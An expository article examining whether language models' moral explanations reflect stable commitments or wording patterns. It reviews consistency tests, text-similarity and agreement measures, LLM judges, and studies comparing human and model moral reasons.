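# Do Language Models' Ethical Explanations Reflect Stable Moral Commitments or Patterns of Wording?

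## The question and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people bring them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, how to divide an inheritance, or what they owe an ageing parent. The reply usually contains a verdict (the judgment or choice) and stated reasoning (the reasons the model writes for it). Much of the earlier research scored verdicts against human opinion. Newer work examines whether the stated reasoning expresses something stable in the model or follows from the wording of the question and a learned way of talking about ethics. The answer matters to anyone who takes moral advice from a chatbot. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary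 people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, including the *New York Times* ethics columnist.

Suppose a woman has spent four years on a novel and asks a close friend whether it is good enough to send to publishers. The friend thinks it is not. A model is asked twice whether the friend should tell her, and it answers yes both times. One explanation reads, "She will hear it anyway, and it will hurt more from strangers." The other reads, "Sparing her feelings today only postpones a harsher disappointment." The two share almost no words but give the same reason, that honesty now prevents greater pain later. A third explanation might read, "She will hear it anyway, but a friend owes her the truth." It opens with the same words as the first but appeals to a duty rather than to preventing pain. Text similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is giving the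 same reason each time.

Even a perfect match in reasons doesn't show whether the model has a stable moral commitment. It might still give weight to later pain if asked tomorrow, in different words, about a different friend. Or it may have answered this way only because the question contained "friend" and "truth", and human writing about friends and hard truths tends to continue like this.

### What a commitment predicts

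A moral commitment is a disposition to give a consideration the same weight wherever it applies, however the case is worded. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a model could meet it without being conscious or responsible for anything. The main schools of moral philosophy all require something like it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, point out that universal rules, stable preferences over outcomes and integrity of character each presuppose commitments that do not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, describe the same requirement as a "coherent policy", a mapping from situations to verdicts that responds only to changes in the morally relevant features.

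Suppose a model is committed to honesty between friends. If someone asks about the novel twenty times, the model should give the same verdict and reason nearly every time, though the wording will differ because models usually pick each next word partly at random. Calling the novel a "manuscript" should make no difference. Adding that the book has already gone to the printer might well change the answer, since the truth can no longer save her from a mistake. The reasons should also bear on the verdict. An explanation about sparing her a worse disappointment supports telling her the truth, but would be a strange reason to keep quiet. Whether the stated reason actually produced the verdict is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness. Finally, honesty should carry similar weight when a colleague asks about a failed presentation or a patient asks about a prognosis.

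The last prediction allows for different verdicts, because even if honesty has similar weight in two cases, other considerations can outweigh it in one and not in the other. Some philosophers, called particularists, also hold that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, so they don't regard uneven weight as a fault in itself. Their view still allows a weaker prediction, that some difference in the facts should explain any change in weight.

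The rival account holds that the model's answers follow lexical patterns, which tie output to particular words or phrasings rather than to their meaning. Stewart-Williams's *AIs Are Dumb and Sexist* describes older experiments in which Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether one may torture a woman to prevent a nuclear holocaust. GPT-4 said yes, but it said no when asked whether one may sexually harass a woman for the same purpose. Torture is the graver harm, so consistently weighing harm would not produce both answers. Stewart-Williams suspects that the model had picked up the discourse of gender equality, in which harassment is a central topic and torture is not. The bias did not appear when the experimenters asked the model directly to rank moral violations, which is hard to reconcile with a standing principle that sexual wrongs are a separate category.

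The two accounts make different predictions on most of the tests, though not on all of them.

| Test | A moral commitment predicts | A lexical pattern predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical question | Same verdict and reasons | Same verdict and reasons |
| Reword it, keeping the relevant facts | No change | Change, if the new words have other associations |
| Change a relevant fact, keeping most words | Verdict or reasons respond | Little change, unless a loaded word comes in |
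| Set the reasons beside the verdict | Reasons support this verdict | Reasons suit the topic and may go with either verdict |
| Move the consideration to another case | Similar weight | Weight depends on whether familiar vocabulary returns |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot show whether its answers reflect stable moral commitments or patterns of wording, because the wording stays the same. Researchers still need these repeats to measure how often the model's answers vary by chance. If a model disagrees with itself on 10% of identical repeats, the rate of change after rewording is meaningful only if it exceeds 10%.

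Even together, the tests in the table cannot fully distinguish a commitment from patterns of wording. Enough overlapping lexical patterns, covering enough wordings, would produce the same results as a commitment on every test. Behaviour alone could not then settle the dispute, because it would be about what happens inside the model.

### Why stability is not enough

A model's explanations must be sensitive to the facts that matter as well as stable. A model that attached "Every person deserves dignity and respect" to every answer would look stable under repetition and rewording. But that sentence fits almost any dilemma, so a reader couldn't learn from it how the model treats the novelist's case compared with the patient's.

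Libert and colleagues recorded a case of one without the other. They placed nine models in simulated jobs, including one as an assistant that signs up customers for a financial service. A customer asks about data policies. The assistant has the answer, but its instructions favour giving a link to the online privacy policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, whether the question was about names and email addresses or medical records. This looked like a firm commitment to transparency, but Claude still chose to disclose after the researchers added two facts that should have settled the matter the other way. The legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. On the versions of this scenario in which every party wanted the same outcome, Claude scored 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.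 This could be called a commitment held too rigidly, but transparency towards a customer hardly requires passing on wrong information, and a model that was weighing the purpose of transparency would have taken that into account.

### Positions between the two

One intermediate possibility is that models talk about ethics in a stable style, invoking dignity, rights and autonomy whatever the case, but without stable reasons. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that current models do this, and call it "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a doctor's choice about telling a patient the truth. A language model then sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principle. It placed 86% of the responses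 in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues put roughly 20% of people. The dilemma made little difference, with average stages on the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas only a third of a stage apart.

Kasat and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that a system with identical outputs for different inputs "is not reasoning about those inputs at all". The stage hardly varied, but a stage describes the type of argument, not its content. Two replies can both be scored Stage 5 while one appeals to a patient's right to know and the other to a promise. A human moral philosopher would presumably also score high on all six dilemmas, and nobody would take that as a sign of ventriloquism. The finding does show that these models readily produce elevated moral language in nearly any setting, so such language is weak evidence of a commitment.

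Another possibility is that models have commitments that hold only in some contexts. Libert and colleagues gave each model a score between 0 and 1 in each of three scenarios, combining steadiness under rewording, orderly response to rising stakes, decisiveness, and correct choices once the parties agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on a chemical spill and 0.21 on the financial service, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.98 and 0.35. Someone who tested either model only on the chemical spill would have concluded that its commitments were stable. Three scenarios are few, and the scores measure verdicts rather than explanations, so these results are only a reason to take this possibility seriously.

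The meaning of such unevenness is disputed. Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone shifted how often models chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and they describe two hypotheses that fit their results equally well. The first is that the model has an underlying policy and the wording of the question adds error to its answers. The second is that the wording partly determines each verdict, so the policy itself is incoherent. The difference matters in practice because training could reduce error around a real policy, but if the policy itself is incoherent, only limits on how and where people deploy the model would help.

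### How training could produce either result

Developers build a model in two broad steps. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its numerical weights to better predict each next word. That text includes advice columns, sermons, court rulings and philosophy seminars, so the model learns how people argue about right and wrong. In alignment training, developers then push the model towards the replies they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating, guided by written principles.

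Training a model to predict text does not determine what it learns in order to do so. Some scholars nevertheless think this training settles the question. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* quotes the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who denies that the output is moral reasoning on the ground that models predict the most plausible continuation of a prompt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), which is otherwise sceptical of human-like descriptions, cites a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when researchers altered that representation. Prediction might similarly reward a language model for tracking promises and harms across thousands of wordings. It might also reward simple associations between words, which may suffice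 for most sentences.

Finding a distinction between moral and neutral content inside a model does not show whether the model has moral commitments. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) builds on a finding by Reblitz-Richardson that a simple classifier can separate the two kinds of content at the earliest layer of the open model OLMo-2, and that it reaches its full accuracy early in pretraining. A commitment would need some such distinction, but the earliest layer has done little more than take in the words, so a lexical pattern would produce the same result.

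Alignment training, too, could produce either stable moral commitments or patterns of wording. Kasat and colleagues argue that raters tend to reward replies that invoke rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm, and that a model can earn that reward by learning to associate dilemmas with elevated language. But raters also see the same considerations in many different cases, and if they reward good judgment consistently, the facts those cases share predict the reward better than any phrase does. Kasat and colleagues themselves mention An and Du (2025), in which reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning improved performance beyond the training examples.

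### Moral performance and moral competence

The most prominent statement of the measurement problem is a February 2026 *Nature* paper by the philosopher Julia Haas, May and other colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. As Freire and colleagues explain, the distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge and performance is the use of that knowledge. We infer human speakers' competence from their performance, but Haas and colleagues think that inference is unsafe for language models. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* illustrates why with a pupil who gets every exam answer right by copying a neighbour.

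Competence requires more than commitment. A model that consistently favoured wealthy people in every dilemma would have a moral commitment as defined above, but nobody would call it competent. Still, competence without anything like stable weights is hard to imagine, so the three difficulties Haas and colleagues raise apply to commitments too.

They call the first the facsimile problem. The output alone does not show whether a model worked through a moral question or reproduced a pattern from its training data. Familiar dilemmas are the worst test, because the training data contain both the dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them. Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes models look more competent than they are. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, found that models generally outperformed non-expert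 humans on published ethical vignettes. When the team wrote new scenarios and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the humans. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Haas and colleagues therefore want cases that a model is unlikely to have encountered, and their best-known example concerns sperm donation. A man is infertile, and his father donates sperm so that the son and his partner can have a child. The man who raises the child is genetically its half-brother. The case resembles incest in wording, since any description of it must put "father", "son", "sperm" and "child" close together, but not in moral structure, because the egg comes from a woman unrelated to the donor. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports that the researchers think a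 model is probably matching patterns if it rejects the arrangement solely as incest.

According to Live Science's *Family Ties*, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine finds donation within families generally acceptable but opposes it where egg and sperm would come from close relatives, so a father should not donate to his daughter. That suggests a sharper test in which a daughter with an infertile husband replaces the son, which changes very few words but completely changes the moral structure. A verdict against the donation to the son would prove little, though. The health-law scholar George Annas objects to such donations because he thinks it too bizarre for the child to have a grandfather as biological father, and a model that gave his reason would not be confusing the case with incest. The test therefore depends on the model's stated reasoning and on whether that reasoning can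 be trusted. The example has also been in the news since early 2026, so later models may well have been trained on the answer.

The second difficulty is that moral cases vary in many ways. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May and his co-authors recommend substituting such details one at a time, some relevant and some not, to see which ones change the answer. Every rewording experiment depends on a moral judgment, because someone has to decide which facts are morally relevant before calling a change of wording irrelevant. In the novelist's case, most people would say it matters that she asked, and an experimenter who dropped that detail for brevity would have written a different dilemma.

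The third difficulty is pluralism. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in moral norms across domains and cultures, while Freire and colleagues stress that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, with no stable standpoint of its own. On either account, some variation is legitimate. A model that reasons by medical ethics in a hospital and by rules of engagement in a military exercise may be doing what its users need. A fair test of commitment must hold the role and setting constant, or show that the change in role explains why the model weighs moral considerations differently.

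### Agreement beyond chance

Nearly all of these tests require someone to decide whether two explanations give the same reason. Usually two people, or a person and an LLM judge, sort explanations into categories such as harm or promise-keeping, and researchers report how often the two agree. Raw agreement misleads when one category is very common, and in moral explanations harm is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate one would expect if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. An example:

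- Two coders each mark 90 of 100 explanations as citing harm, and they agree on 86 of the 100.
- Chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

If each coder had marked only 50 explanations, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 86 matches would have given a kappa of 0.72. When nearly every explanation falls into one category, the correction for chance can lower kappa sharply even for careful coders, because they have few chances to show that they agree about anything else. Likewise, two models that both cite harm in nine answers out of ten will agree most of the time, whether or not they respond to the same features of the cases.

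## How two explanations are compared

Researchers compare explanations in four main ways. They count shared words, compare numerical representations of meaning, count words from moral dictionaries, or ask people or a language model to sort the reasons into categories. Three short explanations of whether to lie to a friend show where each method goes wrong:

- A: "Lying would betray her trust."
- B: "Deceiving her breaks the confidence she placed in you."
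- C: "Lying would protect her trust."

A and B give the same reason against lying, while C gives a reason in favour of it. A good measure should therefore rate A and B as more alike than A and C.

### Shared words

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

A and B give the same reason, but they share only "her" out of 13 distinct words, so their score is 0.08. A and C score 0.67 because they share four of six distinct words, even though their reasons are opposite.

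Some of any overlap comes from common words such as "her" and "would". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) reduces their influence by representing each text as a list of weights, one for each word in the collection. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Researchers usually compare two such lists, **u** and **v**, by their cosine:

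cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each word and adds the results. The denominator corrects for the size of the lists, so a long explanation doesn't score higher just for being long. If the three sentences above are the whole collection, "her" appears in all of them and gets a weight of zero. A and B then score 0, and A and C score 0.29. The score for A and C is an improvement because "betray" and "protect", which differ, now carry the most weight. But TF-IDF does not connect "lying" with "deceiving".

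Word overlap is more useful for detecting stock phrases. If a model's explanations of unrelated dilemmas share long runs of words, the model is probably using stock phrases.

### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The cosine formula then compares the lists as before. Because the numbers no longer stand for particular words, "lying" and "deceiving" can have similar lists, and A and B should score much higher than they do on word overlap.

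But A and C may also score high, because they are about the same thing. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example from a widely used type of embedding model. The model gave two sentences a cosine of 0.82, though human annotators had rated them near-perfect paraphrases, at 0.96. When the second sentence was replaced with a plain negation of the first, the cosine rose to 0.94. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same problem with "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". This is a serious defect for comparing moral explanations, because the main question is often whether a consideration counts for or against an act.

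Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared lists of moral considerations written by philosophers with lists written by models. They counted two considerations as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.70, but warned that embeddings are insensitive to normative content and respond to sentence structure. For part of the analysis, they therefore gave every item the same opening words before comparing them. They also had GPT-5.4 read the full lists, and counted a consideration as unique to one side only if both methods agreed.

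The choice of 0.70 also matters, because a cut-off chosen for one embedding model and one kind of text may be wrong for another. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested different cut-offs for acceptable paraphrases against human annotations and chose 0.75 for one embedding method. For two other similarity scores, changing the cut-off made little difference because the scores barely separated good paraphrases from bad ones.

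Even without a cut-off, an average cosine is hard to interpret. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models from different developers to score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions, on measures such as sentiment and political risk. Each model also wrote a short justification citing specific wording from the call. The average cosine between different models' justifications for the same call and measure ranged from 0.41 to 0.73, depending on the measure, and the average Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.15 to 0.31. Boustanifar and Mansouri read these similarities as generally low. On sentiment, for instance, the models ranked the calls similarly (the mean rank correlation was 0.85), but their justifications had an average cosine of only 0.69.

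Whether 0.69 is low depends on how similar the justifications of different calls are. It would be strong agreement if those averaged 0.20, but if they averaged 0.65, nearly all of it would come from the shared task and format. The prompt also lowered the scores, since managers' answers averaged about 3,900 words per call and two sound justifications could quote different passages. The highest average, 0.73, was for political risk, which every model scored as absent from most calls. Many of those justifications are probably similar because they just state that the call mentions no political risk.

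The cosine was informative, because the models' scores were closer when their justifications were more alike. But similar justifications did not guarantee similar scores. In a Best Buy call that discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave a political-risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen gave 0.00. Both cited the tariffs but disagreed about whether they counted as political risk. Two models could likewise both mention the novelist's four years of work, one as a reason to tell her the truth and the other as a reason to spare her.

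### Moral dictionaries

A moral dictionary lists words under headings such as care, fairness and loyalty, and a program counts how many words from each list an explanation contains. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which takes its headings from moral foundations theory in psychology. Suppose a dictionary lists "betray" and "trust" under loyalty and "protect" under care. A would score two for loyalty, B would score zero, and C would score one for loyalty and one for care. "Lying would not betray her trust" would get the same score as A, because the program counts only the listed words.

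Newer versions are less crude. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used an extended dictionary to estimate the strength of different moral values in each sentence of a model's reasoning, and translated the dictionary to compare languages. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) combined word lists with embeddings. It defined an axis with opposed words, such as those for care and harm, then measured how strongly each justification's vocabulary related to that axis. xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper presents this as evidence that models rely on different moral foundations, and the pattern did resemble the one in the models' numerical ratings of moral scenarios, but a model can mention harm constantly without giving it any weight in its judgments.

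Long explanations also contain more moral words. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) checked for this by repeating its dictionary analysis with Mformer, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text expresses each moral foundation. The patterns held, so length probably did not cause them. Moral register might still have caused them, since the classifier can respond to elevated language as readily as a word count does.

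*Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) tested how much a keyword dictionary contributes to a larger analysis. Three open-weight models each answered three dilemmas ten times, giving 90 responses. One dilemma set public safety against the confidentiality of someone with a contagious disease. A program used embeddings to compare every sentence of each response with three to five standard statements of each of eleven ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It then added keyword counts at a weight of 0.4. A clustering algorithm sorted the responses by their scores into three groups, which Mahajan labels rule-based conservatism, balanced integration and contextual pragmatism.

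Mahajan then set the keyword weight to zero, repeated the clustering, and compared the two sets of groups using the Adjusted Rand Index. This index measures how well two clusterings agree on which pairs of responses belong in the same group. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The result was 0.475, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.346 to 0.645. If every group had 30 members, that score would mean that about 65% of the pairs grouped together in one clustering were also together in the other, compared with about 33% by chance.

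On the same assumption, about a third of the pairs no longer share a group without the dictionary, so Mahajan's conclusion that the groups persist is generous. The groups also became less distinct. Their score on a standard measure of separation, where 1 is the best possible, fell from 0.665 to 0.400. Even a perfect score would show only that the groups didn't depend on keyword lists, because embeddings also respond to wording. Some of the clearest differences between the models were in how they wrote. QwQ averaged 18.1 reasoning steps per response and Gemma 3 averaged 6.4, while the breadth of their ethical profiles did not differ significantly (p = 0.912).

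### Coded reasons and LLM judges

Human coders can read explanations for meaning. A coder with a category for "lying betrays trust" would put A and B in it and leave C out. But if the category is just "trust", all three belong in it. Two coders using that category would agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) and still count opposite reasons as the same.

A short list of categories also makes chance matches more likely. If the categories are equally common, two explanations picked at random match a third of the time with three categories and a fifteenth of the time with fifteen. Kappa corrects for chance matches, but it still treats different reasons in the same category as agreement.

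Zhu and Lazar's study shows how much scores can depend on the breadth of the scoring criteria. They used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with scoring criteria written by philosophers, and found that 44% of the criteria were less general than MoReBench's own instructions required. When they rewrote those criteria, the models' existing answers scored 18.4 points higher on average. Zhu and Lazar see this as the removal of an unfair penalty, and narrow criteria can certainly miss good answers. But because the scores rose without any change in the answers, anyone who reports that models and humans share most of their moral considerations needs to say how broadly the categories define a consideration.

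Human coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge. *One Model, Many Morals*, for example, used a model to label explanations with fifteen phases of reasoning and score them against ten ethical frameworks. The judge can tell "betray" from "protect", but different judges may code the same text differently. Boustanifar and Mansouri found a mean rank correlation of only 0.52 between models across their thirteen measures. The measure closest to a moral category was integrity, defined as an emphasis on ethics, transparency and doing the right thing. Its correlation was 0.32, and only 13% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. An explicit rule did not ensure agreement, which was lowest, at 0.23, when the models had to count specific words and divide by the length of the text.

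Those were mostly small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three of the measures, but not the integrity measure, on 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. Agreement between the two developers' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting task, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 on how clearly managers answered. Averaging several judges' scores helps, and the seven-model average ranked the calls fairly reliably on most measures.

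Judges may also be too lenient. Zhu and Lazar had a judge check whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in a model's list of considerations. It credited Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, with 85.7% of the points and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with 83.6%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. That is possible, since listing considerations is easier than weighing them, but a lenient judge would produce the same result. Researchers could test for leniency by giving the judge a list written for a different dilemma and counting the points it still credits.

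The choice of judge can also favour particular authors. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 judged which considerations were unique to the models and which to the philosophers. Its own lists had the highest ratio of model-only to philosopher-only considerations, 4.44 to 1, compared with 2.26 to 1 across all eleven models. GPT-5.4 may simply have written fuller lists, and the requirement that embeddings agree limits any favouritism, but a different judge would have made the result more convincing.

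The effect of register is harder to rule out, because a judge may assign a more principled reason to "This would violate her dignity as an autonomous person" than to "She'd hate it if you lied to her", even when both explanations rest on the same concern. The high Kohlberg stages that Kasat and colleagues reported could partly reflect their LLM judge's response to vocabulary. Some judges also record an abstention as a verdict, which overstates how often a model takes a position.

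### Rules of thumb

One early method tried to keep wording from affecting the comparison by having a model restate each answer as a general rule. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) used the model Vicuna-13B to write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. Eleven models, from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4, answered the paraphrases. A language model then turned each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short judgment about right and wrong behaviour. Bonagiri and colleagues embedded the rules and measured how consistent they were across the paraphrases.

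Their score, Semantic Graph Entropy, uses the average distance *D* between the embeddings (one minus their cosine) and an entropy *H*, which is highest when every rule is equally similar to the rest. With the scaling used in a short companion paper, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), the score for *n* paraphrases is

SaGE = 1 − *D* × *H* / log *n*

If the rules are all about equally similar to one another, *H* is close to log *n*, whether the rules are nearly identical or unrelated. The score is then close to 1 − *D*, the average cosine, so it has the same difficulty with opposite reasons as any other embedding measure.

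The highest score was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that even the best models were morally inconsistent. That score came from comparing whole answers. On the rules of thumb, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.478. It's also unclear what a consistent model would score, since two answers can have the same meaning but different wording. The companion paper provides a partial baseline by scoring the paraphrased questions, which are supposed to mean the same thing. They scored higher than the answers.

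The rules may add reasons that the answer didn't contain. In one example from Bonagiri and colleagues' prompt, the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting, and the answer is "never." The accompanying rule is that cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win, but the answer didn't mention cowardice.

Human annotators also judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, and they agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.868). SaGE scores for the rules correlated with these judgments at 0.592, compared with 0.561 for whole answers and 0.391 for BLEU, a word-overlap score. Using the rules therefore improved only slightly on using embeddings of whole answers, and the scores for the rules still left about two-thirds of the variation in human judgments unexplained.

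Later work has measured consistency in other ways. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) applied several measures to the same answers, on questions that weren't about ethics. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on whether one answer implied another (48.2 against 41.5), but slightly lower on word overlap (48.1 against 49.9). *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared only verdicts. Five newer model families each gave the same verdict on both versions of a paraphrased dilemma in nine or ten out of ten pairs. Ten pairs leave a wide margin of error, and a model can keep its verdict while changing its reasons. Even so, SaGE's low scores for models from 2023 and earlier are a poor guide to how current models behave.

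### Controls

Every measure needs comparison pairs for which the right answer is known. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) provides a useful template from the task of searching for arguments on one side of a given claim. Arguments on the other side of the same claim are harder to exclude than arguments about different claims, because they share so many words with the right results.

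The equivalent hard case for moral explanations is a pair that discusses the same dilemma but supports opposite verdicts. If such pairs score as high as pairs that support the same verdict, the measure is probably detecting the topic. In a few opposite-verdict pairs, both explanations will raise the same consideration but weigh it differently, so someone should read a sample before treating every such pair as a mismatch.

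Comparing explanations of different dilemmas shows how much similarity comes from style and format. Suppose a model's explanations of the novelist's case and of a patient's prognosis have an average cosine similarity of 0.60. A score of 0.65 between two models' explanations of the novelist's case would then be poor evidence that the models share a reason.

Agreement between human coders gives an upper reference point for a judge's agreement with them. If two careful people often disagree about which reason an explanation gives, a judge that matches one of them perfectly reproduces that person's habits rather than the correct code. The high agreement in SaGE is only partly reassuring, because deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is easier than deciding whether they rest on the same moral reason.

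Coders should also work without knowing which model wrote an explanation or what the researchers expect to find. When they are judging whether the reasons support the verdict, they shouldn't see the verdict either. "She will be hurt" looks like a reason for silence to a coder who knows that the model advised silence, but like a reason to break the news gently to one who knows that it advised honesty. Blinding an LLM judge is harder because it may favour prose that resembles its own, even when the model names are removed. Researchers can first rewrite all the explanations in the same plain style, as long as a person checks that the reasons haven't changed.

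## What different models' explanations have in common

When different models explain a moral verdict, they often cite the same considerations in different words. This overlap could reflect stable commitments, if each model has learned to give those considerations weight. But it could also arise because the models learned the same way of talking about ethics, or because the dilemma makes some reasons obvious.

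### Principles chosen from a list

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge the same cases and pick their reasons from the same lists. The 500 short cases came from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral judgments, with 100 each on commonsense morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and virtue. Three people from a pool of five and all seven models judged each case. The models were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open models from Google's Gemma family or built on it.

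Each frontier model gave the same verdict as the majority of annotators on 88% or 89% of the items, but the reasons matched less well. In the commonsense cases, people and models that judged an action wrong then chose one or more of ten principles as reasons, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues compared these choices by Jaccard similarity, which here measures the overlap in principles rather than words. For questions that allowed only one answer, the score is how often two answers matched.

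| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duty cases | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Status of an excuse, duty cases | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Ground of the judgment, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The three frontier models come from competing companies, yet on the commonsense cases they overlapped with one another far more than people did. Machidon and colleagues emphasise that the models match each other much better than they match people. But people don't match each other very well either, and a typical model's principles are only slightly further from a person's than another person's would be. The overlap between a person and a model (0.350) is 0.07 below the overlap between two people, and on the duty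 cases the gap is 0.03. The last column pools all seven models, so it doesn't show how close the frontier models come on their own.

People and models differ more clearly in how often they chose each principle. On the commonsense cases, both chose harm most often (41.3% of people's choices and 34.7% of the frontier models'). The frontier models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), while people more often chose promise-keeping and truthfulness. On the duty cases, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9%), and the models chose it much less. A model that treats a broken promise mainly as rude or hurtful may well reach the usual verdict, but it could misjudge cases where breaking the promise would hurt nobody.

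The models and the human annotators differed most over excuses. Each duty case pairs a duty with an excuse for not fulfilling it. Annotators judged whether the excuse was reasonable, then classified the situation as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. They chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time and the open models 55.8%. In one case, someone is asked whether they should be paying cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether you owe the toll, but all the models called it morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to the theft rather than to the relation between the excuse and the duty.

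Another of their examples fits this explanation poorly. In it, someone who should walk the dog soon says no because they walked him yesterday. All three annotators called the excuse irrelevant, but several models again chose "morally wrong". The case contains nothing as shocking as a theft. Perhaps those models overreact to very mild wrongdoing, or perhaps they used "morally wrong" as the label for any bad excuse. If they did the latter, much of the gap comes from how they read the form. Machidon and colleagues used a single protocol, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

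All these results describe choices from fixed categories, not explanations in the models' own words. Machidon and colleagues collected free-text reasons for the welfare and virtue cases but did not analyse them, so a shared choice of "harm" could rest on different reasons. The five annotators also shared a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group might have overlapped even less.

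### Reasons in the models' own words

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) analysed free-text explanations. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from commenters and their reasons. Ten models then answered each dilemma as many times as people had. A language model extracted the values from every explanation, and the researchers grouped the resulting 3,783 expressions into 60 values, such as autonomy, care and honesty.

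Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, which is good evidence that they converge on broad considerations. But the models' mentions were far more concentrated. Their top ten values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The study's design probably exaggerates this gap. The human reasons for each dilemma came from about 32 different commenters, whereas each model answered it about 32 times, and one person answering 32 times would repeat themselves too. The commenters had also read the original posts, while the models read retellings by GPT-4o mini. Russo and colleagues used the retellings so that models would not recognise the forum, but a retelling can easily lose the odd details that prompt unusual reasons. Still, neither problem obviously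 explains why the models favoured autonomy in particular.

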